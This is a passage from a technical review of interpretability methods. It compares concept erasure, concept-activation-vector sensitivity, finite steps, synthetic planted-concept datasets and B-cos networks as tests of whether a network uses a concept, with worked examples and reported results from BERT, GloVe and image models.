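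The outcome can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures of several objects, only one of which determines the label, and compares networks trained on different objects. Guided Backpropagation passes this version of the test. Changing the images could not make the density pass in the same way.

### Erasing a concept

A more direct test is to remove the concept from the representation and run the original head on what is left. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected the representations to remove the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they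 measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

BERT's accuracy with the words visible in the input was about 94 per cent before any erasure. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
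| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase from the last layer, but erasing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure, though six is too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The phrase result also applies only to that layer and task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and erasing it from some middle layers had a larger effect.

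Erasure has a simple relation to the two kinds of score when the head is linear, with weights u_k for class k. If v is a CAV of length one, removing its direction changes the logit by

$$l_k\big(h-(v\cdot h)v\big)-l_k(h) = -(v\cdot h)(v\cdot u_k).$$

The first factor measures how far the sample lies along the concept's direction, and the second is the concept sensitivity. For a difference of means, the first factor is the linear-kernel density divided by the length of that difference. The effect of erasure is therefore a density multiplied by a sensitivity, with the sign reversed, so neither score alone predicts it. If a zebra has v · h = 2 and a sensitivity of 1.5, erasing stripes lowers its logit by 3. A horse with v · h = 0 has the same sensitivity, but erasing stripes leaves its logit unchanged. Erasing a blue background also has no effect if the head's sensitivity to it is zero, however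 large v · h is.

This calculation assumes that a projection of zero means the concept is absent. That may not be true in a ReLU layer, where even animals without stripes may have a positive projection on the stripe direction.

Repeated erasure can also detect a use of a concept that a single sensitivity misses. Bai and colleagues warn that if a layer holds redundant information, the concept function may rely on different information than the network does. Suppose a layer encodes stripes twice, and the head uses the first copy while the probe uses the second. The sensitivity is then zero, although the output depends on stripes. Erasing the probe's direction removes only the second copy, but the next probe finds the first, and erasing that too changes the output.

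### Collateral damage

Removing 585 directions from a layer of 768 activations would harm almost any prediction. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed equal numbers of random directions. For the 45 parts of speech, removing random directions caused nearly half as much loss in accuracy. This control may still understate the damage caused by removing directions regardless of what they encode, because the directions a probe picks out probably carry more of the variation between words than random ones do.

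In a second control, they supplied the erased labels as extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 per cent for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing the relations removed other information too. Even a full recovery would be hard to interpret, because the extra labels also raised the unmodified network's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

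Neither control guarantees that the erased directions represent the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could detect objects with probes trained without any pictures of those objects, so the directions erased for "horse" might represent the meadow around it. A change in the output would then show that the network used the meadow.

### Erasing a curved region

Projections can fail completely on the concepts for which Crabbé and van der Schaar designed regions. In the square of four animals, an animal has stripes when h₁ and h₂ have the same sign. If the clusters are equally large, the best fit for the linear support vector machine that Elazar and colleagues use is the zero vector. This classifier does no better than guessing, so the procedure stops before removing anything. Head B would then appear not to use stripes, although its output, h₁h₂, equals the stripes label.

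Giving h₂ a random sign erases stripes from the square, so nobody can tell striped animals from plain ones. Head B's output becomes random, while head A, which outputs h₁, is unaffected, and both results are correct. Giving h₁ a random sign erases stripes just as thoroughly, but it also makes head A's output random, which wrongly suggests that head A uses stripes. The procedure therefore has to erase stripes completely and preserve everything else that the head might use.

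In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase concepts that a network stores non-linearly. They used a kernel, which corresponds to an inner product between long lists of features computed from each representation. They looked for a direction in the space of these features whose removal most hindered a classifier with the same kernel, then trained a small network to map the result back to an ordinary representation.

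They erased gender from GloVe, a set of word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel could predict gender from the vectors with over 99 per cent accuracy. After erasure with a Gaussian kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 69 per cent accuracy, but one using a Gaussian kernel with other settings still reached 96 per cent, and a small neural network reached 97 per cent. None of the kernels they tried for erasure prevented that network from predicting gender.

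Even if a concept region is erased so that its own classifier fails, the head is a neural network and may still be able to recover the concept. If the output stays the same, either the head does not use the concept or it can still recover it after the erasure. Only a change in the output would be informative, and only if the erasure did little damage to other information.

That damage seems to have been small here. The correlation between word similarities and human judgements fell from 0.400 to 0.387 at worst. When BERT's representations of short biographies were used to predict a person's profession, accuracy fell from 76.9 to 74.2 per cent. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained a new classifier on the erased representations for this test, so the result shows which information remained, not how the original model's output would have changed. In 2022, they described thorough non-linear erasure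 as an open problem.

### Taking a finite step

Instead of removing a concept, one can add a fixed amount of it. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* moves the representation a distance α along a CAV w of length one and records

$$l_k(h+\alpha w)-l_k(h),$$

where l_k is the probability of class k. For a very small α, this is α times the concept sensitivity. A larger step also includes the head's curvature.

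The square shows how much that can matter. If tigers are the positive examples and lions the negative ones, the CAV is (1, 0). The table moves a lion's representation from (−1, 1) towards the tigers and past them, for head B and for head C, which outputs h₁² + h₂². Closeness is measured with the Gaussian kernel with γ = 1.

| Step | Representation reached | Change in head B | Change in head C | Closeness to tigers |
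|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | +3 | +3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | (9, 1) | +10 | +80 | below 10⁻²⁷ |

Head C's sensitivity at the lion is −2, which suggests that stripes lower the output. A step of 2 turns the lion into a tiger and correctly shows no change in the output. Longer steps show a positive effect because the head's output rises in regions that contain no animals. The head's formula is defined at (9, 1), for example, but no photograph has that representation. In a ReLU layer, a long step can also produce negative activations, which the head never received in training.

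*Robust Semantic Interpretability* recommends choosing a step that changes the probabilities by 0.001 to 0.1. This limits the effect on the output but does not ensure that the representation is realistic. A density-based method could improve a test of use by also checking how close the representation is to the examples. Even with this check, one pair of animals is not enough, because adding stripes has no consistent effect on head A.

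The paper tested the method on images whose concepts could be altered. In one dataset, T-shirts had a spiral texture and other shirts had a zigzag one. In the other, which contained images of lymph nodes, cancerous tissue had higher contrast than healthy tissue. The true effect was the change in the prediction after a slight change to a test image's texture or contrast. A score was judged by how often it ranked two images in the same order as their true effects, with 50 per cent expected by chance.

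Finite steps were right 64 per cent of the time for textures, compared with 53 per cent for TCAV's local score. For contrast, finite steps were right 92 per cent of the time and TCAV's score 45 per cent. The gap for contrast is the largest among the four layers in the paper's comparison. At the other three, finite steps were right 83 to 91 per cent of the time and TCAV's score 68 to 70 per cent.

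The paper attributes TCAV's failure to the derivative's linear approximation, but its figures cast doubt on this. A step of 0.1, a hundredth of the usual length, ordered 81 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 45 per cent for TCAV at the same layer. The average change in the output grew in proportion to the step, from 0.00002 at 0.1 to 0.002 at 10, so there was little sign of curvature on average. A derivative of the same probability should therefore have performed about as well as the shortest step. The paper describes TCAV's score in one experiment as a cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, and therefore how strongly the output responds. This may explain more of the gap in accuracy than the step length does.

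The paper's analysis of altered images is also relevant to any method that uses a single direction for all images. Adding a texture moved the representations of different images in different directions. The best single direction reproduced only 24 to 44 per cent of this movement by the paper's measure, depending on the layer, and 37 to 84 per cent of the movement caused by changing the contrast. These results support the use of local directions, such as the gradient of a density, though the paper did not test any.

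*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares rankings of concepts that an algorithm extracted from the activations. It removes or restores the concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly the logit changes. The logit changed faster with a ranking by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variation each concept accounts for, than with a ranking by TCAV scores. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices because, like the test, they reflect large changes to the concepts, whereas TCAV scores count how often a small change would raise the logit.

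### Networks with a planted concept

Changes to a hidden layer always depend on an estimate of where the concept is in that layer. Training a network on artificial data avoids this, because the designer decides which properties determine the label. Kim and colleagues used captions, Schrouff and colleagues used coloured bars, and Pahde and colleagues used synthetic birds to evaluate gradient-based scores in this way.

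Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of generated pictures of several small objects that differ in colour, shape, texture and other properties. One class is "striped triangles", so only stripes and triangles should matter. But in a version of the data where triangles were the only red objects, TCAV gave "red" a high score for this class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red, and that the CAV for "red" had partly become a CAV for "triangle".

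Their explanation is plausible, since the two vectors had become more similar, but perfect accuracy does not show that red had no effect. Red could raise the logit of a striped triangle that the network would have recognised anyway, and a positive sensitivity would then be correct. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the logit would show whether red had an effect.

A density might be wrong in the same way. Every red object in the network's training data was a triangle, so a layer may place a blue triangle near the examples of "red".

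Elements also shows that an accurate probe can give an unreliable sensitivity. For the class "solid red squares", TCAV gave "cross" a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate in every layer.

### Logits that are sums of concepts

Another way to know what a network uses is to build it so that its logits are sums of concept contributions. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image network. The autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a larger set of concept activations, most of them zero, and reconstructs the layer from these. The head receives only the reconstruction, so the input can affect the logits only through the concepts.

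The other layers are B-cos layers. Such a layer has no constant terms, and it multiplies each weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input. For a given input, its output is therefore a weighted sum of the input's components, with weights that depend on the input. The same is true of several layers in a row, so the logit for class k is exactly

$$L_k = \sum_j \text{contribution}_j,$$

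with one term per concept. In one picture, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" logit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions outperform approximate measures of importance.

Even when the concepts' contributions sum exactly to the output, they do not give the effect of removing a concept. For example, a single B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) might multiply its weighted sum by the cosine between its weights and the concept activations. With activations (3, 4), the weighted sum is 5 and the cosine is 1, so the output is 5, and the concepts contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Without the second concept, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.08. The output falls by 3.92, more than the 3.2 that the second concept contributed, because removing that concept also lowers the effective weight of the first.

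The autoencoder finds its concepts without human labels, so a person still has to decide what each one means. The contributions also explain only this network, not an ordinary one. But such a network would be useful for testing the scores. If a concept is active in a picture but contributes nothing to the logit, the network encodes the concept without using it there, and one could check whether its density is high and its sensitivity near zero.

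### The missing comparison

There may be no published experiment that tests concept density and concept sensitivity against the same known effects, in transformers or other networks. There are general measures of faithfulness, but they could give misleading results for a density. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) measures how much the output changes when the hidden representation is perturbed, and lists eight versions of this measure. The result depends on the direction chosen for the concept. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) computes an output from the explanation alone and compares it with the network's own output. With this measure, a blue background could predict the answer "horse" just because many horses in the data stand under a blue sky.

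A better experiment would change the inputs. One could train a series of image transformers on generated pictures of objects with varied textures and colours. Texture would predict the label in every network's training data, but how well colour also predicted it would vary across networks, from not at all to perfectly. Comparing a network's outputs for each test picture and a copy that differed only in colour would show how much colour affected the output.

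One would then compute the density, sensitivity, integrated sensitivity and density-gradient score from the same examples at the same layer, and compare each with the measured effects. To suit both kinds of score, the experiment should remove the colour from pictures that have it and add it to pictures that lack it. Some networks should also learn a concept that no linear probe can detect, such as whether two objects match in colour, because regions should have their greatest advantage there.

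In a transformer, later layers use all the tokens' representations, so a density computed from one token covers only part of what the head receives. The experiment could start at the last layer, where many image transformers classify from a single token, and then repeat the test on all tokens together at earlier layers.

Comparing networks that rely on colour to different degrees would test the argument that training makes a layer keep the information the head uses. If the density separated examples with and without the colour less well as networks relied less on colour, a high density would be indirect evidence of use. If the density separated them equally well in networks that did not use colour, while the sensitivity fell to zero, only the sensitivity would have tracked what the output depended on.
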